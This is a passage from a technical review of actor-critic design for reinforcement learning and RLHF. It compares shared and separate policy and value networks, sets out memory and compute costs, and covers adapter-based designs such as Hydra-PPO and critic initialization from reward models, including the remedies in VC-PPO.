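The critic's features carried more information about the level and about how the game unfolds over time, and the policy's carried more about actions, as Raileanu and Fergus would have expected. Garcin and colleagues go further and argue that one set of features generally cannot be ideal for both the policy and the critic. In their example, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The most compact features for the policy record only whether to accept the current part, while those for the critic record the expected return, which depends on how many parts remain.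 An agent with only the critic's features could not tell whether the current part was defective, so its best choice would be to reject every part.

This argument is strongest when a network has limited capacity. A backbone with enough capacity can represent both sets of features, although the two losses may still conflict during training. Garcin and colleagues tested the effect of size on Procgen, using networks of 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. PPO with separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the advantage of separation in these games. The summarization ablation did not control for network size in this way.

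The table shows that the separate policy's features held 37% more information about returns than the shared network's, which is odd because no value gradient reached them. In both designs, the policy captured about 90% of the information available in the observations, but the separate policy's observations contained more of it. The critic can influence those observations even when the networks are separate, because it affects the advantages, the advantages change the policy, and the policy determines which situations the agent encounters. Garcin and colleagues found that this influence on data collection generally lowered performance.

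Their measurements also suggest why value gradients can harm PPO but help PPG. PPG's policy features captured more of the available information about levels than those of PPO with separate networks (75.5% against 52.3%), yet PPG performed much better, so memorizing levels can't be the only thing that matters. When Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase, performance improved only if the value loss was applied to large, varied batches. They conclude that such batches favour features that help predict returns in any level. A single PPO batch is much less varied, so its value gradient is more likely to teach the network details of the levels in that batch.

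Garcin and colleagues found that plain PPO did better on Procgen with separate networks, both on training levels and on new ones, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had found that it did worse. Differences in tuning, code or the choice of training levels could explain the conflicting results. There is fairly good evidence that Procgen agents can benefit from well-timed value gradients, but the claim that they need a shared network is unsafe until someone reproduces both results in the same program.

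### Why Procgen and summarization pointed in opposite directions

In September 2020, OpenAI researchers published two papers with opposite advice on sharing. Cobbe and colleagues called sharing "critical" in Procgen, while the summarization team reported a clear advantage for separate networks. The table lists some differences between the two comparisons.

| | Procgen | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
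| Policy at the start of PPO | untrained | pretrained on text and fine-tuned on example summaries |
| Data for PPO | 100 million steps of play | at most 48 million tokens |
| Coefficient for the shared network | tuned in a sweep | not reported |
| Reward model to copy for the critic | none | available, and used in the main experiments |
| Better design for plain PPO | shared | separate |

The most likely explanation is that game agents have to learn their features during reinforcement learning, while language models already have theirs when it starts. This is an inference that neither paper tests. If it is correct, training on the value loss would add fewer useful features to a language model and could damage more of the existing ones.

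The robot experiments fit this account. A simulated robot's input is a short list of numbers instead of an image, so the network has less to learn from a value loss, and separate networks usually did better. Cobbe and colleagues similarly conjecture that sharing matters in Procgen because its inputs are images. The result from Garcin and colleagues does not fit, because their agents also learned from images without pretraining, yet plain PPO did better with separate networks. This account may therefore explain part of the contrast, but tuning or the critic's starting weights could explain the rest.

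An experiment could test this explanation by changing only the starting weights. Researchers could train a network to imitate skilled Procgen players, then run PPO from that network and from random weights. For each start, they would compare a shared network with a swept value-loss coefficient, a value head behind a permanent stop-gradient, and a separate critic that starts from the same backbone as the policy. If the explanation is right, the shared network should perform best from random weights but lose its lead, or fall behind, from the pretrained ones. The explanation is wrong if the shared network keeps the same lead from both starts.

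A useful experiment would run the same three designs on the summarization task, with policies taken from early and late in pretraining and compared at equal KL divergence. The separate critic would start from the supervised model, to remove the reward model's influence. If the inference is right, the harm from sharing should grow with the amount of pretraining.

The game results are more useful for understanding why sharing helps or harms than for choosing settings for RLHF. They show that a shared network can still perform much worse than other methods after its coefficient is tuned, and that the timing and variety of value updates can matter more than the number of networks. These effects may be much larger or smaller in a language model with a thousand times as many parameters. Memorization may also work differently. As with game levels, a critic can reduce its loss by recognizing prompts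 that earn high scores whatever the policy writes. But a Procgen agent in these tests returned to the same 200 levels for 25 million steps, while an RLHF run may use each prompt only a few times, which gives the critic less opportunity to memorize it.

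## Memory costs, and designs that share weights but separate the gradients

A developer with a fixed number of GPUs may rule out a separate critic before considering interference, because a second network of the policy's size doesn't fit in memory. Several designs avoid most of the extra memory use and still prevent the value loss from updating the policy's weights.

### What a second network costs

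Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. In mixed-precision training with Adam, the network computes with 16-bit numbers while the optimizer keeps 32-bit ones, so each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes.

| Stored for each trained parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
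| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes, for its weight. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 112 GB each and the reference and reward models take 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB. Replacing the critic with a value head on the policy reduces the total to about 140 GB.

These totals leave out *activations*, the intermediate results that a forward pass stores for the backward pass. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, processing one 800-token sequence at a time, would need 220 GB on each GPU, including 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. They scaled this rough estimate up from a smaller model because the full run did not fit on their machine. Their software split Adam's 12 bytes per parameter across eight GPUs, so each GPU held a total of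 5.5 bytes per trained parameter. By the count above, the four models would then need 105 GB on each GPU, close to the estimated 112 GB.

The second network also makes training slower. By the earlier count, with four gradient steps per batch, a critic as large as the policy adds 13 forward-pass units to the 15 units for a run with a value head. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a batch of 512 answers of 500 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter critic adds about $4.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or about 15 seconds on eight GPUs that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

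All of this assumes that the critic is the same size as the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter critic for every policy size, so the critic's memory use relative to the policy's varied greatly.

| Policy | Memory to train the policy | Memory to train the 6-billion-parameter critic | Critic's memory relative to the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 2,800 GB | 96 GB | 3% |
| 6 billion | 96 GB | 96 GB | 100% |
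| 1.3 billion | 21 GB | 96 GB | 460% |

Using a value head instead of a separate critic would have saved almost no memory with the largest policy, but with the smallest, the critic took up far more memory than any other part of the run. Memory is therefore a good reason to share weights only if the separate critic would be a substantial fraction of the policy's size.

### A value head behind a stop-gradient

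A detached value head needs no more memory than an ordinary one. One update works like this:

1. The backbone runs over the answer and produces a hidden state $h$ at each position.
2. The policy's head turns $h$ into token probabilities, from which the program computes the policy loss.
3. The value head receives a copy of $h$ that the program treats as a constant, and predicts $V = w \cdot h$.
4. The value loss sends its gradient, $e\,h$, to the head's weights. The gradient $e\,w$, which would otherwise enter the backbone, stops at the copy.
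5. The optimizer updates the backbone on the policy loss alone and the value head on the value loss alone.

In the earlier example with $h = (1, 2)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.3)$, the prediction was 1.2 and the target 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a detached head's weights change to (0.58, 0.26), which lowers the prediction to 1.10. The hidden state does not change, so token B's probability stays at 73.1%.

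The policy and the critic now have no trainable weights in common, so the value-loss coefficient acts as it does on two separate networks.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, used this design for an agent that navigates simulated dark factories using sound and depth readings. The agent is built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also accepts audio and images, and it can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. They rejected a separate critic because it would duplicate a large backbone. They also rejected training the shared backbone on both losses because the gradients can interfere, particularly while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns.

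Their settings take advantage of the separation. The value head's learning rate is $10^{-3}$, 100 times the rate for the LoRA adapter that trains the backbone. Before training the policy, they train the head alone for up to 100 updates, which cannot change the policy. The value-loss coefficient is 0.5. Because they use Adam and clip each group of parameters separately, it probably matters little unless the head's gradients are about as small as Adam's $\epsilon$, which they set to $10^{-5}$.

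In factories it had not seen during training, the agent reached its target in 90.6% of episodes when only the target made sound, and in 60.0% in the noisiest setting. These figures measure the whole system, including a new reward design, so we can't determine from them how much the stop-gradient contributed.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes a detached head for language-model agents that act over several turns. The head has two layers with 1,024 hidden units and reads the policy's last hidden state just before each action. It trains on data from the ten most recent training steps, which provides far more training than one batch would. Because the head is detached, training it on old data does not change the policy.

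Although the head itself uses few resources, its targets take a lot of compute to produce. At one or two points in each of 128 trajectories, the program generates four continuations of up to 15 turns and records their outcomes, which yields about 850 new targets per step. Generating these continuations may use far more compute than the head saves.

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of training a shared transformer with and without the critic's gradient. It studies robot control and uses TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and whose critic scores individual actions. Blocking the critic's gradient gave about the same performance as using two separate transformers. When the actor's and critic's gradients both trained the shared transformer, their norms grew to extreme values and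 performance collapsed.

The result supports the idea that a stop-gradient can replace a second network, but it is weak evidence about how badly an ordinary value head would perform in RLHF. TD3's critic learns from targets that depend on its own predictions, which can compound errors. TD3's actor also improves by following the critic's gradient, whereas PPO uses the critic only to compute advantages.

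### Whether the policy's features are enough

A detached head can use only the information already in the policy's hidden states. The policy loss trains the backbone to choose tokens but does not require it to encode how likely the answer is to succeed.

Suppose half of the policy's partial solutions to a math problem contain an early slip. Solutions with the slip end up correct 20% of the time, and the others 80%. If the hidden state no longer distinguishes the two cases, a detached head can do no better than predict 0.5 for both. A critic with its own layers could detect the slip in the text and predict 0.2 or 0.8 accordingly. Its predictions would explain 36% of the variance in the returns, the most any critic could explain at that point, while the detached head's would explain none.

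For a pretrained model, the evidence suggests this is less of a problem than it sounds. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression to predict the average reward for a prompt from the policy's hidden states. Their method, POISE, works on problems where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The regression's inputs are the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, the same average over the last few tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. On Qwen3-4B these total 5,123 numbers, all from a forward pass that the policy runs anyway. By the count above, training a separate 4-billion-parameter critic would take 64 GB of memory.

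They compared such regressions with separately trained critics of the policy's size. The policies included a 120-billion-parameter model, and the tasks included math, coding and following instructions. The regression was competitive and often more accurate, but it had the advantage of using hidden states from a generated answer. The critic in this test predicted one value for the whole sequence without that information.

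Comparing the policies each method produced is more useful for choosing a design. The scores are averages over seven math benchmarks for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 25.8 |
| PPO with a separate critic of the policy's size | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE, prompt features only | 1 | 47.5 |
| POISE, each answer's baseline predicted from that answer | 1 | 40.7 |
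| POISE, each answer's baseline predicted from the other answer | 2 | 50.1 |

The full method did slightly better than PPO with a full-size critic, and it also averaged higher when Choi and colleagues trained on six kinds of task. A gap of 0.8 points is too small to show that the regression is better, but the result casts doubt on the claim that a critic needs billions of weights of its own.

The score of 40.7 comes from predicting an answer's baseline from the finished answer itself, which is an easy mistake to make. If the reasoning shows that the answer is correct, the regression may predict 0.9, which leaves an advantage of only 0.1. For a failed answer it may predict 0.1, which gives an advantage of −0.1. The more accurate these predictions are, the less the policy learns from the answer, and the gradient becomes biased. Choi and colleagues avoid this by generating two answers to each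 prompt and predicting each one's baseline from the hidden states of the other. An ordinary critic also avoids it, because its prediction before a token depends only on earlier text.

POISE predicts one value per prompt, so it shows that hidden states contain information about how hard the problem is for the policy, but not that a detached head could find the slip in the example above. The separate critic in the table predicted a value at every token, yet it did no better than POISE. Either finer credit assignment helped little on these problems, or the critic was not accurate enough to provide it.

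*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small network that reads a language model's hidden state at each step of an answer and learns to predict the reward. A sparse set of coordinates in the hidden state encoded the model's estimate of value from that point. At least some models therefore contain token-level value information, but this does not establish that a detached head can match a full critic.

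A detached value head can also be given better inputs. Huang and colleagues add the fraction of the 100-step limit that remains. For the same sounds and depths, the expected future reward is lower at step 95 than at step 5, and the policy's hidden state does not reliably indicate the current step. The single-network version of Phasic Policy Gradient instead lets the value loss train the backbone in occasional separate phases. The critic could also have a small set of its own trainable weights throughout the network.

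### Separate adapters on one frozen model

A LoRA adapter changes a large weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices. Two adapters on the same frozen model give the policy and the critic different weights:

$$W_\pi = W + B_\pi A_\pi, \qquad W_V = W + B_V A_V.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 128 for that matrix has about 1 million, because each thin matrix is 4,096 by 128. One training step works as follows:

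1. The program switches on the policy's adapter and generates the answers.
2. It switches both adapters off and runs the frozen model to get the reference model's probabilities.
3. It switches on the critic's adapter and computes the values with a value head.
4. It combines these values with the rewards to get the advantages.
5. The policy loss trains the policy's adapter, and the value loss trains the critic's adapter and the value head.

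When the actor and critic use separate adapters on one frozen model, no value gradient reaches the policy, just as with two full networks. The critic can also adapt its features at every layer, which isn't possible with a detached head. However, computing values requires another pass through the frozen model, because the two adapters produce different hidden states.

This design roughly halves the computation in each backward pass. The program still carries gradients down through every layer, but it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. An update then takes about two units instead of three, so over four gradient steps the critic adds nine units instead of 13.

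UB, a reinforcement-learning library, uses this arrangement in its PPO trainer. Its documentation page, *PPO*, describes swapping the two adapters on one backbone as a way to share parameters "without interference". The policy and critic have separate learning rates, both $10^{-5}$ by default, and the value-loss coefficient defaults to 0.5.

### Hydra-PPO

Santacroce and colleagues took the idea furthest, by getting all four models out of one. They first train a base model with two heads, one that predicts the next token and one that scores a finished answer. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

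$$L = L_{\text{token}}(x, y_w) + 0.1\,L_{\text{reward}}(x, y_w, y_l).$$

The first term trains the model to write the preferred answer, and the second trains it to score that answer above the rejected one. The PPO stage then freezes this model and adds two adapters. With both adapters off, the model serves as the reference model through its token head and as the reward model through its scoring head.

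They tested this design, Hydra-PPO, against designs that use more memory and against Joined Hydra-PPO, in which the policy and the critic share one adapter. The table applies the earlier memory count to a 7-billion-parameter model. They used adapters of rank 128 on every linear layer of Llama 7B. One such adapter has about 320 million weights and needs 5 GB of memory to train.

| Design | Full copies of the model | Adapters | Weights, gradients and optimizer state |
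|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO with a separate critic | 4 | 0 | 252 GB |
| Full PPO with a value head | 3 | 0 | 140 GB |
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 2 | 66 GB |
| LoRA-PPO with adapters switched off for the frozen models | 2 | 2 | 38 GB |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 24 GB |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 1 | 19 GB |

Giving the critic its own trainable weights takes 112 GB of memory in full PPO but only 5 GB in Hydra-PPO, which uses adapters. Saving memory is therefore a poor reason to let the value loss train the policy's weights when adapters are used.

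The measurements on Llama 7B agree with this. The runs used eight GPUs with 80 GB each, and the memory figures are per GPU.

| | LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO | Joined Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size per GPU | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Memory for the models | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB | 14.3 GB |
| Memory for activations | 12.5 GB | 52.8 GB | 51.4 GB |
| Total memory | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB | 67.9 GB |
| Inference time per sample | 17.23 s | 4.88 s | 4.63 s |
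| Update time per sample | 1.52 s | 1.59 s | 0.38 s |
| Total time per sample | 18.75 s | 6.47 s | 5.01 s |

The totals are similar because Santacroce and colleagues used the saved memory to process four samples at a time. With one sample at a time, Hydra-PPO would have needed about 29 GB. The larger batch also explains the 65% reduction in time per sample. Nearly all of that reduction came from faster inference, which includes generating the answers, while updates took slightly longer than in LoRA-PPO.

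A second adapter added 1.6 GB of memory and made updates take about four times as long. Running the network once for each adapter, instead of once for both, should only double the update time. Switching between adapters or less efficient code may account for the rest. Updates were a small part of the total time, so the slowdown added only 24% to the joined version's time per sample.

To compare quality, they asked GPT-4 to choose between the models' answers and computed each model's expected win rate against the others.

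| Model | Llama 7B, four datasets | OPT 1.3B, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Two-headed base model, before PPO | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5% | 52.3% |

Hydra-PPO beat Joined Hydra-PPO on both models, though the joined version won narrowly on one of the four Llama datasets, a mixture of data for chat assistants. On the summarization task with Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO won 53% of direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost 24%, and the rest were ties. On StackExchange questions, the joined version often learned to repeat its answers, as LoRA-PPO did, while Hydra-PPO avoided this.

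Santacroce and colleagues report that Joined Hydra-PPO was highly unstable and that they needed several attempts to find workable settings. They suspect that combining the policy and the critic amplified PPO's existing instability. Hydra-PPO was generally as stable as LoRA-PPO.

This is better evidence of interference in a language model than OpenAI's summarization ablation. Both versions of Hydra-PPO start from the same two-headed model, so the reward model and the critic's starting weights are the same. The value loss trains the policy's adapter only in the joined version, but that version also has fewer adapter weights, with one adapter of 320 million weights for both tasks instead of one for each. A joined adapter of rank 256 would have matched the separate version's total, and a joined adapter with a stop-gradient before the value head would have tested for interference directly.

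The comparison with LoRA-PPO is harder to interpret because the two methods started from different models. Hydra-PPO did better on Llama 7B and worse on OPT 1.3B. Santacroce and colleagues think that the larger Hydra model had a better reward model, and that the smaller one lacked the capacity to both predict tokens and score answers. The OPT scores fit this explanation, because the two-headed model was already 5.6 points behind the ordinary supervised model before PPO began. Joint training thus lowered performance by itself. A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate reward model and using two adapters only for the policy and the critic, which would take another 14 GB of memory with a 7-billion-parameter model.

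### Small critics and idle networks

A developer can instead keep two networks and shrink the critic. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how small the critic can be, using Qwen3 models on math problems.

| Policy | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | one of 0.6 billion | improved on the base model, but less than with a critic of the policy's size |
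| 14 billion | one of 1.7 billion | could not reliably guide the policy |
| 14 billion | one of 4 billion | learned effectively |
| 14 billion | two of 1.7 billion | substantial gains |
| 14 billion | two of 4 billion | best results, about 3 points above GRPO |

These results do not give a safe ratio of critic size to policy size. A critic one thirteenth the size of the policy helped the 8-billion-parameter model, but a critic one eighth the size of the policy failed with the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger policy also trained on a harder set of problems. InstructGPT's critic was about one twenty-ninth the size of its largest policy, but it started from a reward model for the same task.

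Adding a second small critic helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of their predictions has an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The second critic therefore removes none of the variance at $\rho = 1$ and a quarter of it at $\rho = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues found that two critics from the same pretrained model, trained on the same data, gave nearly identical predictions. They therefore split the answers to each prompt between the critics, so that both see every prompt but learn from different answers.

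By the memory count, two critics of 1.7 billion parameters need 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for one of 14 billion. Liu and colleagues measured about 20% lower peak memory, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. They also report better scores than PPO with a full-size critic, but their method also ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most and removes the entropy bonus at the 20% where they disagree most. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that small critics predict better. In their tests, larger critics steadily improved the policy's best score.

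The program can also save GPU memory by keeping idle networks in the host computer's ordinary memory and copying each one to the GPUs when needed. This works because generating answers requires only the policy's 16-bit weights, and the program can update the policy and the critic one after the other. For four 7-billion-parameter models, this offloading reduces the peak for weights and optimizer state from 252 GB to 112 GB, the amount for one trained network. A policy with a value head has the same peak, so offloading removes the shared design's advantage in GPU memory.

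Copying 112 GB to or from the host takes about 0.3 seconds if each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the network and has a 50 GB-per-second link to the host. Moving the policy out and the critic in, and then swapping them back, takes just over a second, compared with 15 seconds for the critic's passes in the earlier example. Offloading doesn't shorten those passes, and it doesn't suit systems that generate new answers while they train on old ones, because the policy is then never idle.

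Dropping the critic is now the most common choice, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). *Le Critique* (2026) attributes the shift to the burden of maintaining a second model and to the better results that critic-free methods often give when the critic fits poorly. RLOO resembles GRPO but leaves each answer's own score out of the average used as its baseline. Both methods need about as much memory as PPO with a value head, but they need several answers per prompt to compute the baseline. For a batch of $B$ answers, with $m$ per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the policy gradient under a fixed baseline is $(\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b)/B$, where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance among answers to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance between prompts. A batch of 512 answers covers 256 prompts at $m = 2$ but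 only 64 at $m = 8$, which makes the second term four times as large. However, a small $m$ makes the baseline noisy, because at $m = 2$ RLOO's baseline for each answer is a single score of 0 or 1. In their tests on six kinds of task, RLOO with two answers per prompt scored within half a point of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight. POISE, which used two answers per prompt and a regression on the policy's hidden states, beat both by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

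## Whether the critic should start from the reward model

A separate critic can start as a copy of another network, and since OpenAI's 2020 summarization models the usual choice has been the reward model. A value head on the policy can't start this way because it shares the policy's backbone, which has to start from the supervised model for the policy to write sensible answers. Copying only the reward model's output layer would help little, because its weights are fitted to hidden states that reward-model training has changed.

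Santacroce and colleagues avoided this obstacle in Hydra-PPO by training one network both to generate responses and to score them before PPO began. A developer who trains the reward model as a LoRA adapter could also start the critic from a copy of that adapter and give the policy a separate adapter on the same backbone.

The reward model, like the policy, usually starts from the supervised model, so a value head on the policy misses only the reward model's training on comparisons. In Hugging Face's summarization reproduction, that training was one pass over 92,858 pairs.

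### Reward-model outputs for unfinished answers

The case for initializing the critic from the reward model is that the reward model's layers already represent the features that raise or lower the score. At the last token, its output is the score, which equals the return apart from the KL penalty. Hugging Face adds that this initialization can greatly improve the first gradients to the policy and reduce the policy's drift, but it cites earlier work for this and did not test it.

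The argument against starting the critic from the reward model is that the reward model's training loss depends only on its output at the last token, not on the numbers it produces at every earlier position. Hugging Face printed some of these earlier numbers for a 1-billion-parameter policy's summary, which ends "leave me alone?" and scores 0.65.

| Token | Reward model's output after the token | Difference from the final score |
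|---|---|---|
| Be (first token) | −4.87 | −5.52 |
| for (fifth token) | −7.04 | −7.69 |
| me | −3.93 | −4.58 |
| alone | −1.83 | −2.48 |
| ? | 0.24 | −0.41 |
| end marker | 0.65 | 0 |

Hugging Face found that the reward model's outputs before the end marker were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model it examined. If a critic started as a copy of this reward model, its prediction would jump from −3.93 to −1.83 at "alone" and then to 0.24 at the question mark. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no KL penalty, "alone" would get an advantage of about 4.4, although the whole summary scored only 0.65.

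A value head that starts at zero would be off by 0.65 at every position. Before the end marker, the copied reward model is further off than that at every position in the table except the question mark. Zero is a good guess because Hugging Face had shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. So in this example, any benefit from copying the reward model would have to come from its layers, because most of its outputs are less accurate than a constant zero.

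Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that reward models' outputs partway through an answer were little better than guessing at predicting which answer was preferred. He trained reward models on seven base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and compared their outputs halfway through two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer had the higher output 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On complete answers, the same models gave the preferred answer the higher output 84% to 94% of the time.

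The critic's target can also differ from the reward model's score on complete answers. If a program divides the scores by their standard deviation outside the reward model, a critic copied from that model starts on the wrong scale. With a standard deviation of 3, its predictions would be spread three times too widely. Hugging Face avoided a similar mismatch in the mean by storing the shift as a bias in the reward model's output layer, so the copied critic includes it.

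The KL penalty also lowers the return below the score as the policy drifts from the reference model. In Hugging Face's two over-optimized runs, with $\beta = 0.05$, the average return from the first token ended up about 2.5 and 4.3 below the average score. Only a critic that keeps training can adjust to this change.

### How a low start can shorten answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, blamed starting the critic from a reward model for a complete failure of PPO. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), writing a long chain of reasoning before each answer. A program scored only the final answer, 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and there was no KL penalty. The baseline followed two common practices, setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and starting the critic from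 a reward model.

Accuracy fell as soon as training started, and the answers became much shorter. The scoring program was unlikely to give short answers higher scores, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They plotted the critic's values and the advantages against token position and found that the advantages were more positively biased for earlier tokens. In their explanation, the reward model gives early tokens low scores because the answer is still incomplete there. The critic's predictions therefore rise along the answer, and these rises add up to a positive bias in the advantages.

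For example, suppose the model writes a four-token answer to a prompt for which every answer scores 1. The true value is then 1 at each position and every true advantage is 0, but the critic's predictions start at 0.2 and rise by 0.2 per token.

| Token | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
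| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and so writes shorter answers, but this explanation is incomplete. Equal shifts cancel at $\lambda = 1$, as in the earlier three-token example, so the advantages in the $\lambda = 1$ column do not bias the policy gradient even though they are the most inflated.

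When $\lambda$ is below 1, predictions that are too low affect stopping and continuing differently. Suppose the policy could also end the answer at the second token and still score 1. No prediction follows the end of an answer, so stopping has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for any $\lambda$. The advantage of continuing is also 0.6 at $\lambda = 1$, but it falls to 0.57 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.2 at $\lambda = 0$, because it then depends partly on later predictions that are also too low.

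The gap of 0.03 at $\lambda = 0.95$ is small because the answer is short. If the predictions rise evenly from 0.2 to 1 over 4,000 tokens, each step is 0.0002. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the weights on all later steps add up to about 20, so continuing from the first token gets an advantage of 0.004, while stopping at once gets 0.8. Even if such short answers scored only 0.5 on average, stopping would get 0.3, and the update would favour it over continuing.

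This mechanism follows from the formula for GAE, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it separately. It would explain why the same initialization and the same $\lambda$ worked for Hugging Face's summaries of at most 53 tokens but failed on long reasoning. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper that Yuan also worked on, describes a collapse that fits this mechanism, in which a model trained with ordinary PPO began to answer without reasoning first.

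### Value pretraining and decoupled GAE

Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, which together make up value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is *value pretraining*:

1. Freeze the policy and sample answers from it.
2. Train the critic on the observed returns, which means using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets, until the value loss and the explained variance level off. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for.
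3. Save the critic and start PPO from it.

The value loss fell in two stages. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast first stage as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slower second stage as learning which tokens help. A brief warm-up may cover only the first stage. With value pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed.

The second remedy, *decoupled GAE*, addresses a problem that arises during PPO. The critic's target includes the advantage, so it depends on $\lambda$. The final reward enters the target with weight $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens still to come. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight at the first token of a 48-token summary is about 9%. The weight is 0.6% with 100 tokens still to come and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ with 1,000.

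The rest of the target comes from the critic's own later predictions. As those predictions improve, information about the reward moves back toward the early tokens, very roughly 20 tokens with each round of training. An 8,000-token answer would need about 400 rounds, although features common to many positions could speed this up. With $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, every position gets the observed return as its target immediately. The policy can keep a smaller $\lambda$ for its advantages to reduce their variance.

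Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any value function in this way without additional bias. Their derivation supports this only for the baseline, $V(s_t)$. If the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in later value predictions can still bias the gradient. The safety of decoupling therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which is a reason to combine it with value pretraining.

The table gives the results with a limit of 8,000 tokens. All scores are for a single attempt at each problem. GPQA is a set of difficult questions, and Codeforces is a set of programming problems.

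| Method | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | – | – |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 on AIME, compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9, which is still a large rise. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

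The ablation is less informative than it looks. Yuan and colleagues say that removing either remedy lowers performance, but their table has no run without value pretraining. They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1.

| Policy's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run labelled "without decoupled GAE", so they are probably the same run. If so, the rise from 29.4 to 41.9 measures the benefit of lowering the policy's $\lambda$, and the comparison does not include a pretrained critic with $\lambda = 0.95$ for both networks. The earlier rise, from 5.6 to 29.4, would then combine the effects of value pretraining and a higher $\lambda$.

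*VAPO* gives stronger evidence for both value pretraining and decoupled GAE. It reached 60 points on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without value pretraining, the same method collapsed and never exceeded about 11 points. Removing decoupled GAE lowered the score by 27 points. However, *VAPO* includes other changes to PPO, and the size of each effect may depend on them.

The best length of value pretraining is uncertain. After 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 150 steps of pretraining may have caused overfitting. However, the GPQA score was only 0.1 points lower with 150 steps than with 100, and the Codeforces score was 0.3 points higher, so the evidence for overfitting is weak.

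None of these experiments compares the reward model with another set of starting weights for the critic. They show that a long-reasoning run can fail if the critic isn't trained before the policy updates begin, which is a reason to train it first, whatever weights it starts from.

### Experiments that compared starting points

Three reports describe direct comparisons, none of them with a table of results.

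| Source | Starting points for the critic | Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | reward model, or supervised model with a new head | reward model | similar after early training |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) | reward model, or supervised model | reward model | reward model better after about 20 iterations |
| *Tulu 3* (2024) | general reward model, or the policy's starting model | program | reward model better |

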